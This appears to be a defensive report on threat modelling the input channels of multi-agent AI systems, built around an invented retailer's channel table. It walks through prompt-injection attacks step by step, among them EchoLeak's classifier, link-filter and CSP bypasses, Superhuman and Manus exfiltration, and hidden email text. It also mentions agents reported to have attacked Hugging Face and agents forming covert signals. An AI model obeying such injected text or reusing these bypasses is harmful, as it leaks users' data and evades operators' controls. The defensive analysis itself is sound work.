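# Threat modelling the input channels of multi-agent AI systems

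## What multi-agent systems, prompt injection and threat modelling are

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language models that pass work to one another and use software to act on the outside world, for example by searching the web, answering email, changing database records or paying invoices. An online retailer might have one agent that reads customers' messages and another that issues refunds. The models work from text, much of it from people outside the company. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone writes text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. Threat modelling is a much older engineering practice in which a team works out in advance how a system could fail and what to do about it.

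### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that can call tools and act over several steps. The model itself only reads text, or in some cases text and images, and produces text. Ordinary software around it does everything else.

A model's context is everything it reads before producing its next output. The software first assembles the context from the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the task. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for making agents harder to attack, describes the loop that the agent then runs. At each step, the model reads the context and writes either a signal to stop or a tool call, which names a tool and the values to give it, such as a record lookup and an order number. The software runs the tool and appends the call and its result to the context, and the model reads the whole context again. In a simplified form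 of the paper's notation, cₖ = cₖ₋₁ ⊕ (aₖ, yₖ), where cₖ is the context after step k, and ⊕ means appending the action aₖ and the tool output yₖ to the previous context.

This loop never removes old text, so a web page that the agent fetched at step one is still in the context at step five, when the model produces the call that sends an email. On AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with planted attacks, Wen and colleagues found that in four-step tasks an injection in the first tool output succeeded about four times as often as one in the second. Some of that gap exists because a later injection has fewer steps left to affect.

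The loop can start automatically. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in other countries, describes "triggers", which are conditions that start an agent. If an incoming email is a trigger, a stranger can start the agent by emailing it.

### Delegation, and actions that nobody approves

An orchestrator, or router, is the agent that splits up tasks, assigns them to specialised agents and combines their results. Each specialised agent has its own context and usually its own tools. It reads the orchestrator's message and sends back a result, which the software adds to the orchestrator's context much as it would add a tool output. An agent that has never opened a web page can therefore receive text from one through another agent.

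Designs differ in how much outside data they let through. In Wen and colleagues' system, worker agents handle outside data in separate contexts, and only values that fit a fixed format return to the main agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend defined roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear limits on each. They also point out that some systems create new sub-agents while running, so a diagram from the design stage may not list every agent.

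*NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) summarises interim advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which starts with the choice of how much people oversee an agent. A person may act on the agent's suggestions, approve each of its steps, or leave it to act entirely alone. An unsupervised system is one in which no person approves individual actions before they take effect.

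A person who approves a model's output before it takes effect often knows things that the model's context does not contain. An accounts clerk may know that a supplier has not changed banks, or find it odd that a complaint about a late parcel has ended in a payment. Without the clerk, the software makes the payment as soon as it has parsed the output. The operator still has logs, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the concern that agents can act faster than people can review. Logs are also harder to read when several agents are involved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a faulty payment that results from a chain of small decisions by planning, retrieval and execution agents, where investigators struggle to find the decision that caused it. They advise using agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks,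 which, taken literally, would rule out most agents that make payments.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker addresses the model, for instance by typing into a customer chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text in content that the model processes, such as a web page or an attachment. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC article by technical director David C, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate has no access to the tool, but the recruiter supplies the CV, and the model treats the hidden line as part of its instructions.

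Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, most work had assumed that the attacker was the user, who could mainly attack their own session. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could reach other people's sessions remotely, and demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing chat and on their own test applications. They distinguished passive delivery, where the attacker publishes something and waits for a system to retrieve it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it, typically by email. They also anticipated an email assistant that spreads an injection like a worm, and an application that writes an injection into memory shared with others. The demonstrations are now too old to show much about how often an attack works on a current model, but the delivery routes are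 still relevant.

An attacker does not always need to give an agent an instruction. Wen and colleagues distinguish injections that change which tools an agent calls from injections that change the values it passes to them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) goes further, arguing that even an agent that never follows outside instructions can do harm by acting on false data. For example, a forged invoice with the wrong account number contains no instruction to the model. It is not strictly prompt injection, but it arrives by the same routes and can lead to the same payment, so a threat model has to include it. "Payload" here means the attacker's text or data, whether or not it contains an instruction, in whatever form it reaches an agent.

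### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Security engineers tend to approach prompt injection with SQL injection in mind. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type SQL and get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this because the developer fixes the query's structure first, leaving slots for the visitor's input that the database treats only as values.

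*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from values, but English has no grammar that separates instructions from data. The same words, "Cancel the order", are an instruction when the operator writes them and data when they appear in an archive of old complaints.

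David C makes the argument at the level of tokens, the words or fragments of words into which software cuts everything in the context. The model predicts the next token from the sequence so far, and the developer's instruction and the candidate's CV are both just parts of that sequence. There is no separate machinery for each, as there is in a database. Developers can put tags around the CV, train the model to give priority to the developer's text, or run an injection detector. David C thinks such measures can make attacks harder, but that they add a distinction the underlying technology doesn't have. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

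He objects to the SQL comparison on practical grounds. People who learned web security know SQL injection as a flaw with a proper fix, and they may expect prompt injection to have one too. He thinks there is a good chance it never will. A team that expects a fix will focus on keeping bad text out and do too little to limit the damage when it gets in. He also recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted SQL and done little about the risk, and he fears that generative AI is heading for a similar wave of breaches.

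Others find the family resemblance more useful than he does. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* groups prompt injection with older flaws such as buffer overflows, where attacker data spills into the part of memory that controls a program. So does *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), which also offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in current designs. The proof has three parts:

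- Once all text shares one internal representation, the model cannot reliably recover where a given piece came from.
- Untrusted text enters the computation that determines the output, through attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others.
- Training is finite, while the ways of wording the same instruction are not.

The result applies only to architectures without an enforced separation, so a future design might escape it. It rules out a perfect defence but does not establish how rare successful attacks could become. People still disagree about the long run, but there is very little disagreement that anyone deploying agents on present models has to place the important limits outside the model.

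### The confused deputy

David C's preferred comparison comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates source code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered that directory, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

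A confused deputy is a component that someone without its authority induces to use that authority on their behalf. Hardy attributed the problem in his example to a compiler that had both its own authority and its user's, but no way to indicate which it was using. He observed that the code was correct when written and became wrong when the compiler got an extra permission. Agents go wrong in the same way. An agent that only summarises email can do limited damage, but connecting it to the refund system changes the risk even if its instructions stay the same.

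Hardy's solution was the capability, an object that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and typing the name of the billing file would have no effect. David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" and that no equivalent solution exists inside the model. A designer should therefore judge an agent by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools.

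Deputies can also form a chain. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical scenario made up of ordinary elements. A procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts, and other agents have come to rely on its outputs. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and, through the agent, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit log shows these as routine actions by a trusted agent.

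### Threat modelling and its four questions

Braiterman, Shostack, Marcil and colleagues (2020), in the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, define threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy. Most versions of the practice come down to four questions:

1. What are we building?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

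*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) now prefers "What are we working on?" to "What are we building?" as the first question. Shostack thinks "building" suggests that a team must analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are expensive to change. He would have each team study its own piece, and he is wary of ever wider analyses because fewer of their findings are actionable. This advice is awkward for multi-agent systems, because a payload can enter through the email team's agent and do its damage through the payment team's, and neither team would see the path by looking only at its own part.

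Teams usually answer the first question with a diagram of components and the data that flows between them. They mark the trust boundaries on the diagram, which are the points where data passes between parties or components with different authority. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats prompt assembly as a trust boundary. Its guidance is to record which outside sources feed the context, what the system remembers, which tools it can call and where a person must give approval. These details should describe how the system actually runs, which often differs from the design documents.

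For the second question, OWASP, an organisation that publishes free security guidance, warns against filtering for the most important threats too early, since nobody can rank threats they have not found. For the third, Shostack lists four ways to respond to a risk: mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer it. Eliminating a prompt injection risk usually means taking a tool away from an agent or dropping the feature. The fourth question is harder to answer for AI than for ordinary software because one passed test proves little when, as Microsoft notes, the same input can produce different outputs.

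The contents of a finished threat model are fairly settled. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft for people who write web standards, requires a description of the system, with a diagram and a dictionary of its parts, and a discussion of the threats and the responses to them. Openly accepting a threat counts as a response. OWASP adds a list of assumptions that someone can check later, and a way of validating the model and confirming that the actions worked. For agents, DIGIT reports interim advice from the NCSC that organisations should also document which activities are inside and outside the system's intended scope before they deploy it. A threat model for prompt injection should also state the risk that remains after all the controls are in place, because they will not remove all of it.

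### The assumed attacker

A threat model must also specify the attacker. The rest of this report assumes an attacker who controls content that at least one agent reads, but does not control the agents, the models or the servers they run on. The attacker can send an email, open a chat as a customer, post a product review, publish a page that a research agent may find, or run an outside website whose responses an agent reads. Anyone with an email address can be this attacker, and can try again with different wording if the first attempt fails.

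This attacker is not an employee and cannot rewrite the developer's instructions, alter a model's training, log in to the operator's machines or steal the keys agents use to identify themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat insiders and stolen agent credentials as serious threats in their own right. An operator has to deal with those threats through access control and key management, regardless of what its agents read.

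## How to list every input channel

The attacker described above needs an agent to read text that they wrote, so the first job is to list every place where that could happen. An input channel is any route by which text, images or data enter an agent's context. Some of these routes lie entirely inside the company, such as a note that one agent leaves for another. A team can build the list in four steps:

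1. Write down the agents, tools, stores and triggers.
2. Draw the data that flows between them.
3. For each agent, list every source that can reach its context.
4. Answer the same six questions about each source.

An invented online retailer serves as the example. It has six agents, all of them unsupervised.

### Agents, tools, stores and triggers

| Agent | Job | What it can do | What starts it |
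|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Splits up tasks, assigns them and combines the results | Call the web, records and payments agents; order outgoing email | A report from the email or chat agent; a nightly job |
| Web research | Looks up products, prices and suppliers | Search the web and fetch pages | The router |
| Email | Handles the customer service mailbox | Read and send email | Each incoming message; the router |
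| Customer chat | Answers customers on the website | Reply to the customer; save a note of the conversation | A customer who opens the chat |
| Customer records | Finds and updates customer details | Read and change the customer database | The router |
| Payments | Issues refunds and pays suppliers | Instruct the payment provider | The router |

The retailer also has two data stores that agents use, a shared memory and the customer database. Ordinary tools that hold data, including the mailbox, its calendar and any shared folder, count as data stores too.

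This list should come from the code and configuration. It should include a tool that a developer connected for a test if the software still offers it to the model. Triggers should have their own column because they determine which agents an outsider can start. At the retailer, an outsider can start the email and chat agents. Those agents' reports then start the router, and only the router can start the payments agent.

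### The data flows

The retailer's diagram has a box for each component and arrows for these flows:

- The web, email and chat agents report to the router.
- The router gives the web agent its tasks, calls the records and payments agents, and can order the email agent to send a message. The records and payments agents return their results to the router.
- Every agent writes a summary to shared memory when it finishes a task. The router reads shared memory at the start of each task.
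- The chat agent saves its notes in the customer database, which the records agent reads.

People often draw the request but leave out the reply. The router's call to the records agent looks like outgoing data, but the reply adds text to the router's context, including anything a customer once typed into that record.

Components without an obvious role in the conversation are also easy to leave out. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of a security filter that rewrites a database query and loses part of its meaning, so the query returns the wrong data. Filters, summarisers and file converters all change what the next agent reads, so each should have its own box.

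### The sources that reach each agent

The team then takes one agent at a time and lists everything the software can put into that agent's context. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, a procedure based on his own security reviews, Schneider (2026) warns against stopping at the obvious inputs. Tool responses, retrieved documents and messages from other agents are possible entry points.

The context of the retailer's router, for example, can contain the developer's instructions, descriptions of the other agents, the report that started the task, entries from shared memory, results from the records and payments agents, and error messages. No outsider sends any of this to the router directly, so a team that listed only "user inputs" would list none for it, even though the router can order a payment, a record change or an email.

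The team can check the list by saving the full context from some real runs and matching every passage to an entry. Any passage without a match came through a channel that the list is missing. The sample should include failed runs, since many error messages appear only in those.

Two sources need separate rows if they differ on any of the six questions below, or if different software turns them into text. For example, anyone who can email the retailer can also attach a file, but attachments get their own row because they go through a converter before the agent reads them.

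### Six questions about each source

The first thing to record is who can write to the source. For an internal source, this usually means both the component that wrote the entry and the people whose words the entry may contain. For example, the email agent writes summaries to shared memory, but a summary of a stranger's email may repeat the stranger's wording.

The next question is how the system authenticates the writer, if at all. Authentication identifies whoever delivered the text, who may not have composed it. An entry in shared memory might be verified as coming from the email agent, with no record of the stranger who wrote the text. Sometimes even the agent's identity is missing. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes twenty agents that log in to a database with one shared password. The database log shows only the shared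 login, so an investigator cannot tell which agent ran a suspicious query. In such a system, every agent that has the password counts as a possible writer.

The team should also note whether an outsider sends the text or an agent fetches it. Greshake and colleagues distinguish these as active and passive delivery. A sender can choose the moment and the target, while a single published page can reach the agents of many companies. A channel can involve both, as when a shopper types a gift message into the checkout form and the records agent fetches it the following week.

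The team can list the agents that read a source mostly by following the arrows in the diagram. The list should include every agent with permission to read the source, even those that rarely do.

For persistence, it helps to record whether the text outlasts the task and whether it outlasts the session. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers report both when they test attacks on agents. Copies need their own entries, because the email agent's summary of a malicious email stays in shared memory after someone deletes the email.

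The last question is which sinks the readers control, meaning the actions through which they could do harm. This depends on each agent's tools. The retailer's email agent is instructed to send messages only when the router orders them, but the sending tool works without an order, so outgoing email is one of the agent's sinks. The team should also include actions that an agent can order others to take. Nguyen and colleagues describe one agent that can read customer data but not send email, and another that can send email but not read customer data. Each set of permissions looks reasonable, but the data can leave the company if the first agent passes its output to the second. Following such chains from end to end is a separate job that depends on these entries.

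### The retailer's channel table

| Channel | Who can write to it | How the retailer authenticates the writer | Sent or fetched | Agents that read it | How long it lasts | Sinks those agents control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email text | Anyone with the address | Checks on the sending domain, none on the person | Sent | Email | Until someone deletes it | Outgoing email |
| Attachments | Anyone with the address | As for email text | Sent | Email | Until someone deletes them | Outgoing email |
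| Calendar entries | Anyone who sends an invitation | As for email text | Sent | Email | Until someone deletes them | Outgoing email |
| Customer chat | Anyone who opens the chat | Login for questions about an order, otherwise none | Sent | Chat | One conversation | Replies to customers; database notes |
| Web pages and search results | Anyone who can publish or edit a page, or post a review | None | Fetched | Web research | One task | Web requests |
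| Checkout form fields | Any shopper | Login, or none for guests | Sent, then fetched | Records | As long as the customer record | Record changes |
| Chat notes in the database | Chat agent, in words that may be the customer's | The chat agent's database login | Fetched | Records | As long as the customer record | Record changes |
| Tool descriptions | Search service and payment provider | The service's own credentials | Fetched | Web research, payments | Until the service changes them | Web requests; payments |
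| Payment provider's responses | Provider, quoting names and references that others typed | The provider's credentials | Fetched | Payments | One task | Payments |
| Error messages | The software that failed, often quoting the rejected value | None for the quoted text | Returned after a failed call | The agent that made the call | One task | Whatever that agent controls |
| Reports and results to the router | The other five agents, repeating text from their sources | The software identifies the agent | Sent | Router | One task | Orders for payments, record changes and email |
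| The router's orders | Router, repeating text from its sources | The software identifies the router | Sent | Web research, email, records, payments | One task | Web requests, email, record changes, payments |
| Shared memory | All six agents, repeating text from their sources | The agent's login, with no record of the original author | Fetched at the start of each task | Router | Until someone deletes it | Orders for payments, record changes and email |
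| Instruction for the nightly job | Developers | Staff login | Sent | Router | Until someone changes it | Orders for payments, record changes and email |
| Agent directory | Developers | Staff login | Fetched | Router | Until someone changes it | Orders for payments, record changes and email |
| Logs | All software, quoting text from outside | None for the quoted text | Neither | None | 90 days | None |

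Every agent also writes to shared memory, which the last column omits to save space. That column includes web requests because the address an agent requests can contain data, so fetching a page can send information out of the company.

The payments agent is more exposed than its short list of inputs suggests. It reads little besides orders from the router and responses from a contracted provider, but the second column shows that the router may repeat text from any of its own sources. Those include reports from all three agents that deal with the public, as well as shared memory, where an entry could be months old. If the table listed only the immediate writer, the row for the router's orders would contain only "router", and nobody would examine it further.

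The table includes the nightly job, the directory and the logs, even though an outsider cannot use them at present, because each entry records an assumption that someone can check later. For example, the logs are listed as not read by any agent, which will no longer be true if someone adds an agent to summarise the week's errors.

### Channels that are easy to miss

Teams can miss a channel that arrives with a more familiar one. A team that lists "email" may forget the attachments. Many mailboxes also add invitations to the calendar automatically. The email agent may check the calendar weeks later, before it proposes a date for collecting a return, and read titles and descriptions that a stranger wrote.

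Form fields are easy to overlook because the form has nothing to do with AI. The retailer's checkout page may be years older than its agents, and the people who maintain it may not know that an agent reads the delivery instructions. An agent may also read names, company names, gift messages and return reasons. Any free-text field in a database that an agent can query belongs on the list.

Error messages often quote the value that caused the problem, even though they look like text written by the system. Suppose a shopper enters an overlong address, the records agent tries to copy it to another field, and the database rejects it with a message that repeats the address in full. The shopper's text has now entered the agent's context a second time, in a message that appears to come from the database.

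Developers usually read a tool's description once, when they connect the tool, while the model may read it at every step. An outside company that runs a tool also writes its description and may be able to change it. Baek and colleagues list poisoned descriptions among the threats that enter between an agent and its tools. They also list "rug pulls", in which a tool behaves properly until people trust it and then turns malicious. The team should therefore record who can change a description after approval and whether anyone would notice.

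Some systems have a directory where agents look up other agents and what they can do. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) describes an attacker who adds a malicious agent to such a directory or alters a legitimate agent's entry. The retailer's directory is a configuration file that only its developers can edit. A company whose agents find partners in a public marketplace would need a very different answer in the second column.

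Huang also warns that attackers can poison monitoring data, mainly to hide an incident from the security team. Logs become an input channel once an agent reads them. They collect text from almost every other channel, including chats, email subjects and failed form entries, so that agent would receive input from nearly everyone who can reach the retailer.

Scheduled jobs are hard to spot because the job may contain no outside text. The retailer's nightly job starts the router on unanswered cases, and only developers can change its instructions. But the router begins every task by reading shared memory. Text that an outsider got into memory during the afternoon can therefore affect the job at two in the morning, when no outsider has just sent anything and nobody is likely to be watching.

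Agents may also open channels that nobody drew on the system diagram. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the OpenAI agents that attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026 did this. One precaution is to list every place that two or more agents can both write to and read from, such as a temporary folder or a comment field, whether or not they are supposed to use it.

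### Published lists as a check on the table

A team can find gaps in its table by checking it against threat lists that several organisations and researchers have published. These lists are much less useful as a starting point, because they sort threats in different ways, and only one of those ways is close to sorting by where text enters the system.

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, is the oldest in common use. Its six categories are spoofing, tampering, repudiation (someone can deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Applied by data flow, it means asking about all six for each arrow on the diagram. For the arrow from the chat agent to the customer database, the questions might be these:

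- Could someone chat as another customer?
- Could someone alter the note after the agent saves it?
- Could a customer later deny what they wrote?
- Who else can read the note?
- Could a flood of chats fill the database?
- Could the chat agent write to fields other than the notes?

The retailer could have a good answer to all six and still have an open channel, because a customer can get a payload into the note by typing it into the chat, which is how the system is meant to be used.

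Schneider makes this criticism of STRIDE at the level of whole systems. He reviews an imaginary office assistant's email intake, document retrieval, model and tools one at a time, and each part passes. He argues that such a review would also have missed EchoLeak, a critical vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot, because each step in this kind of attack is legitimate. He recommends applying STRIDE to the path an attack would take as well as to the separate parts. For an inventory, STRIDE is mainly useful because it makes the team examine every arrow, which helps it find arrows that lead somewhere unexpected.

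Huang published MAESTRO through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, to address gaps like these. It divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. Huang lists threats for each layer and then looks for threats that cross between them. At the retailer, going through the layers turns up the customer database and shared memory (data operations), the logs (evaluation and observability), and the directory (agent ecosystem). An application team could easily have left out the logs and the directory.

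Much of the rest concerns stolen models, poisoned training data and compromised servers, which the attacker assumed here cannot reach. Huang gives surprisingly little space to prompt injection, naming it as a threat to open-ended conversational agents but not in the lists for the seven layers. A team that went through the layers mechanically could therefore finish without asking who can write to the mailbox.

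Software can do some of this work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a scanner called TITO that searches a code repository for model calls, tool registries, memory systems and channels between agents, and assigns what it finds to MAESTRO's layers. The scan is a good check on the first two steps because it works from the code rather than anyone's recollection. It is less likely to show that strangers can send calendar invitations, because that may depend on a mailbox setting outside the repository.

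OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) applies OWASP's list of agent threats to multi-agent systems. *00 - Overview*, the opening page of a playbook based on the guide, presents MAESTRO as a complement to that list, whose layers provide a structure for finding threats. Schneider uses four factors from the guide as a final check on coverage: non-determinism, autonomy, agent identity management, and communication between agents. A team can apply the last two directly to the channel table by asking how the router verifies that a report came from the chat agent, and whether every message between agents has a row.

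The guide's worked examples include an expense reimbursement system. According to the playbook's page of case studies, these are plausible scenarios, not accounts of real incidents. A team can model its own analysis on them, but they aren't evidence of which channels attackers use.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt proposed 17 further classes of threat in August 2025. They judged that the OWASP guide did not cover ten of them and only partly covered the other seven. They call their approach anticipatory, meaning that it includes threats that could occur as well as those that already have.

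Most of their classes concern how agents fail together, often with no outsider involved. In one, the meaning of a task gradually changes as agents pass it along a chain. In another, agents produce the keywords that an automatic evaluation looks for without doing the real task. These failures matter to anyone running such a system, but they add few channels to the list.

Three of the classes do help with the table. "Multi-agent context confusion" includes an agent that reads a message board and must distinguish between messages from agents with different roles, so a shared board may need a row for each kind of writer. "Unsafe delegation escalation" covers a checking agent that inherits permission to carry out tasks, which would make its entry in the last column wrong. "Emergent covert coordination" covers agents that develop private signals, for instance to get past a content filter, and comes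 closest to the problem of channels missing from the diagram.

Baek and colleagues produced the list best suited to an inventory. They reviewed 66 studies from 2022 to 2026 and sorted the threats into 32 families, using a four-part notation, 𝒯 = ⟨𝒮, ℬ, 𝒫, 𝒜⟩. 𝒮 is the part of the system affected, ℬ is the boundary through which the threat enters or spreads, 𝒫 is the security property it violates, and 𝒜 is the kind of agent architecture in which researchers have tested it. The main boundaries separate agents from humans, other agents, tools or services, and the environment. Other categories cover infrastructure, supply chains and governance.

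The four main boundaries for each of the retailer's six agents give 24 combinations, few enough to check in an afternoon. Some will be empty, and the team can record why. The boundary labels are too coarse to replace the table, though. In one of their worked classifications, anything a tool returns counts as crossing the boundary between agent and tool, whatever document or service it came from. A contracted payment provider's response and an anonymous blogger's page would get the same label, so the team still has to ask who can write to each channel.

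The 𝒜 label also shows how thin the evidence is for systems like the retailer's. Baek and colleagues would call its design hierarchical, since one agent directs the others. Of the 26 families they class as functional or interaction threats, only two are labelled as tested on hierarchical systems: leaks of private data from an agent's context, and attacks on the identity of agents or the messages between them. Some studies labelled simply "multi-agent" may have used hierarchical designs too, and they stress that a missing label does not mean a threat cannot occur. A team therefore cannot dismiss a row in its table merely because nobody has demonstrated the attack on a system like its own.

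### How much the published frameworks cover

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure coverage by scoring 16 security frameworks on a three-point scale against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, grouped into nine categories. The guidance on agents from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Five threats were not covered by any framework. Non-determinism and data leakage had the lowest average scores, at 1.231 and 1.340, while the researchers had expected a minimum average of 2.

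The figures are only as reliable as the list of threats behind them. To make that list, the team wrote a description of multi-agent systems in 86 chapters and had a generative AI model propose threats to each part, which produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI carried out the first round of review, and the literature survey meant to examine each threat was unfinished when the paper appeared. The list is broad enough to include monitoring dashboards that do not work with screen readers, which is a real fault but not clearly one that a security framework needs to cover.

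The prompts also required the model to explain how each threat differed from those already known for single, stateless models, so the list tends to leave out ordinary problems. A malicious email that takes over an email agent is probably one of the most important rows in the retailer's table, yet a framework could cover it thoroughly and get little credit for it in this comparison.

The headline number also conflicts with another claim in the abstract, which reports that the best framework covers 65.3% of threats overall but that no framework covers a majority of any single category. Overall coverage is a weighted average of coverage in the nine categories, so it cannot exceed 50% if no category does. The two claims must use different definitions of coverage, and the higher figure most likely counts partial coverage.

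Even on a generous reading, the best framework leaves about a third of this list uncovered. This is consistent with the gaps Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt found by a different method, although neither study shows how many real channels a team would miss by relying on one framework. The retailer would do better to check the table against two lists that sort threats differently, such as MAESTRO's layers and the boundaries Baek and colleagues use, than to pick the framework with the highest score.

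## Text that outsiders send by email and customer chat

Email and customer chat are the two channels through which any outsider can start one of the retailer's agents. The outsider chooses when to send the message, which could be at three in the morning or an hour after a real supplier has sent an invoice. The text reaches a model before any person sees it.

An attacker can send an email with a false sender, markup that a mail program does not display, attachments and a long thread of earlier messages. A chat message is usually a few lines of plain text, but the attacker gets an answer within seconds and can use it to write the next message.

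### What a model reads in an email

A mail program displays a formatted message, but the model often receives the underlying text, which can include content the reader does not see. Forcepoint, a security company, tested this on an undefended email summariser, using a message with invisible instructions. According to ReversingLabs, the software sent the model 1,009 characters, of which a reader would have seen 537. The summary left out much of the real email and gave an invoice amount more than five times the true one. Microsoft (2026) describes characters that stay hidden without special styling, because most fonts do not display them.

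A team can look for hidden text by comparing what the model receives with what a mail program displays. Removing hidden text is worthwhile, but it helps the retailer less than it would help an office where people read their own mail. Attackers hide instructions from the human recipient, and since nobody at the retailer opens the email, an attacker can use visible text.

An attack can use visible text even where people read the mail. Ahmed (2026) reported a case in September in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*. The latest sender supplies the earlier messages quoted in an email, and can edit them or make them up. A forged thread could show a manager approving a refund. In IT Brew's *In summary* (2025), Gartner analyst Dennis Xu raises another possibility, a visible command somewhere in a 20-page email.

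A payload can also be short enough to fit in an email's subject line. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrates one, sent to a Gmail user, that led Google's Gemini assistant to open a web address containing the subject of another email in the mailbox. Attachments can carry payloads too. In Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, a user asks an agent called Manus to summarise a PDF, and instructions in the PDF lead the agent to expose its own machine to the internet without asking anyone to confirm.

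The same email may affect one agent and not another. Permiso Security tested crafted emails on Microsoft's Copilot assistant and found it most susceptible in Teams and less so in Outlook, according to Mynavi News' *Copilotにフィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (2026). Copilot ignored or refused some attempts. A team that tests one agent on a mailbox therefore learns little about a second agent that reads the same mailbox.

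### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak is the best-documented email attack on a widely used assistant. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and Teams chats, and only employees can talk to it. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how researchers at Aim Labs got data out of it by sending an employee an email:

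1. The email looked like workplace guidance. Its instructions appeared to address the employee and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about some ordinary topic, such as annual leave. Copilot searched the employee's data for relevant passages, and one of them came from the email.
3. The model now had the attacker's text and the company's private data in the same context. It followed the instructions, picked out the most sensitive information and wrote it into the web address of an image.
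4. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. A content security policy (CSP), which lists the domains a page may load from, would have blocked the attacker's server. The researchers went through a Microsoft Teams address on the list, which fetched the outside address for them and so delivered the data.

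The second step depends on how such assistants search. Many convert each passage into a point in a mathematical space, where passages with similar meanings lie close together, and retrieve the passages nearest to the question. A short email occupies one point and will match few questions. Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on many workplace topics, expecting the software to split it into passages that would each get their own point. Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's search worked, but Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

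People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though the employee does have to ask Copilot a question. An attacker wouldn't need anyone at the retailer to ask a question, because each incoming message starts the email agent. The long email would also be unnecessary, since the agent reads every message.

Ravia thinks the underlying fault is an "LLM scope violation", his term for untrusted text making a model use trusted data that the text's author has no right to see. He says no setting available to customers would have prevented the attack. Aim sold a product to block scope violations, so he had a commercial reason to present them as a new class of threat. Hardy's confused deputy already describes most of the problem. But the idea usefully suggests checking what private data is in any agent's context while it reads email.

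Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished patching it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *EchoLeak* (2025), a later case study, found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

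Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, described a similar attack in January on the email assistant Superhuman AI. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one malicious email caused the assistant to send the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's Google Form. The assistant's CSP allowed images from Google's document domain, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form there can store data sent in a web request. In both cases, the allowed domains included one that an attacker could use to collect or forward data.

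### Manus and the email that ran code

In 2026, the security research group Salt Labs tested the connection between Manus and Gmail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the researchers first sent an email with a hidden instruction. Manus began to carry it out, but a separate security mechanism stopped the action and the agent warned the user. The researchers pointed out that, although the attack was blocked, Manus had tried to obey the email instead of treating it as data.

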